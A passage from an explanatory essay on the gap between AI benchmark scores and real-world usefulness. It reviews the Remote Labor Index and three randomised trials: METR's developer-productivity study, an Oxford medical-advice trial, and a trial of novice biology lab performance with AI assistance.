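The Remote Labor Index offers a sharper comparison because it uses real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web applications, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the result. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably when the benchmark came out. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. GPT-5.5, which is newer than the model that matched the experts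 on GDPval, reached 6.3%.

Both benchmarks use work that people are paid to do, so knowing that a benchmark is "realistic" isn't enough to predict a score. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both to correlate with real usefulness. But much of a job consists of finding out what the task is. They note that the benchmark tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't show that a model could do a whole job.

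### Efficacy and effectiveness

In all these comparisons the model worked alone. Most people use a model to help them with a task, so the result also depends on them.

Medical researchers distinguish efficacy, which is how well a treatment works under ideal conditions, from effectiveness, which is how well it works in ordinary practice. Fewer than one in 100 women who use the contraceptive pill perfectly become pregnant in a year, compared with about seven in 100 with typical use, because people forget to take it. Both numbers are correct, but a woman choosing a contraceptive needs the second unless she is unusually careful.

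A benchmark score is closer to efficacy. The model receives a clear, complete problem, and its answer counts as the outcome. Outside the test, a person decides what to ask, what to mention, whether to ask again and whether to believe the reply. Suppose the household-goods company's assistant correctly tells a customer that she has 14 days to return a lamp, but she trusts an old forum post that gives 30 and sends the lamp back too late. A grader would still mark the reply correct. Even a representative sample of customers' messages, like those OpenAI replayed to forecast misbehaviour, can't show what people do after reading the answer.

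A benchmark also has no control group. If customers would have read the correct rule on the website without the assistant, even an accurate assistant gives them no benefit.

A randomised trial can measure both things. The company could randomly assign customers to the assistant or the old help page, then count how many in each group return their goods on time. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, so a difference between them probably comes from the assistant. But the customers in the trial may still differ from other customers. The result of a trial in February may not hold at Christmas, when different customers ask different questions. Three trials of AI assistance, all more careful than most, have this limitation in different forms.

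### Experienced developers on their own projects

METR ran its trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs or adding features, from projects they already worked on. The tasks took about two hours on average. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

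The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). METR points out that leading models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified without help, which is one reason the result surprised experts. The maintainers' later verdict on such patches makes the result a little less surprising, because a developer who has to check and repair a patch may save no time. In the trial, developers accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions.

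The tasks were real work that the developers would have done anyway. But the developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. People who know the code that well have little to learn from an AI tool. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how the tools affect beginners, or experts starting a new program. Many of the developers also had little practice with Cursor, and the trial can't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the developers' habits.

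METR began a larger study in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February 2026. This time the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no change, so neither result clearly shows that AI saved time.

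METR did not trust these estimates, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. These were probably the tasks on which AI helped most.

Suppose, for example, that a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and that AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 25% of the time overall. If the developer holds back half of the tasks on which AI helps, only a third of the submitted tasks benefit, and the trial measures a saving of about 17%. If the developer holds back all of them, it measures no saving. Random assignment can't correct this, since it applies only to the tasks that developers submit. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before,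 but that its data were poor evidence of how much.

### Medical advice to the public

Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, ran a trial at the University of Oxford with 1,298 adults in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, each about someone with a medical problem, and agreed on the right answers. Each participant read a scenario and had to imagine being that person at home, then say what might be wrong and what care to seek, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

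Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine.

Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in at most 44.2%. The control group chose the right care about as often as these participants and named a relevant condition more often, in a little under half of cases.

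The transcripts show that participants often left out important symptoms, and that the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations. Even when a model did mention one, many participants didn't include it in their answer, perhaps because the model had also suggested other conditions and they couldn't tell which to believe. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and a model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

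The researchers also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition about 60% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results poorly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard. Benchmarks such as *τ²-Bench*, in which a language model plays the customer, may have the same problem.

The trial sampled people broadly but used only ten medical problems, the double standard that Brunswik complained about. Ten problems are enough to show that a model's score alone can greatly overstate what its users achieve, but too few to estimate how often people in general get useful medical advice from chatbots.

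The participants weren't ill, either. Someone with a real headache can notice new symptoms and has a strong reason to keep asking, but may also be frightened or confused. It isn't clear which of these effects matters more. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Finding out would require testing them in conversation rather than on another exam.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

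AI companies and governments worry that models could help untrained people make biological weapons, partly because the models do better than experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Shen Zhou Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such knowledge helps people do hands-on laboratory work.

They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Participants worked alone, without being taught the techniques, on five tasks that together stand in for the process of producing a virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group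 they came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

Too few people succeeded in either group for this to be good evidence that AI made no difference. The ratio between the two success rates has a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the AI group's true rate could be a quarter of the other group's or more than double it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

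Other results point to a modest benefit. 68.8% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059), and the AI group did so about six days sooner. People with AI also got further through most of the steps. After the trial, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

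The difference between efficacy and effectiveness appears within the trial. The figures for growing cells count everyone, including people who dropped out. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without it (p = 0.025). This second comparison better reflects the effect on people who use the help as intended, but it is less reliable because the people who stay to the end may differ between the two groups despite random assignment.

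As in the Oxford trial, people got less help from the models than benchmark results would suggest. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of unhealthy cells may be more useful to a model than a beginner's description. Those who used the models more didn't do better. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences that novices could not catch, though an expert might have. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold the equipment.

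Most of the participants were undergraduates from around Boston, and half were studying a biological subject. A person who wanted to cause harm might be more persistent, have skilled friends and work for longer than the trial's eight weeks. But the trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which such a person would first have to obtain, and it tested the steps separately instead of as one project. So its success rates could be lower or higher than those of the people governments worry about.

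The trial also tested only models from the summer of 2025. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues warn against using its results as an estimate of the worst case, since later models make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences and people are getting better at using the models. A trial like this one takes months, so its models are already old when it is published, whereas a benchmark can test a new model within hours of its release.
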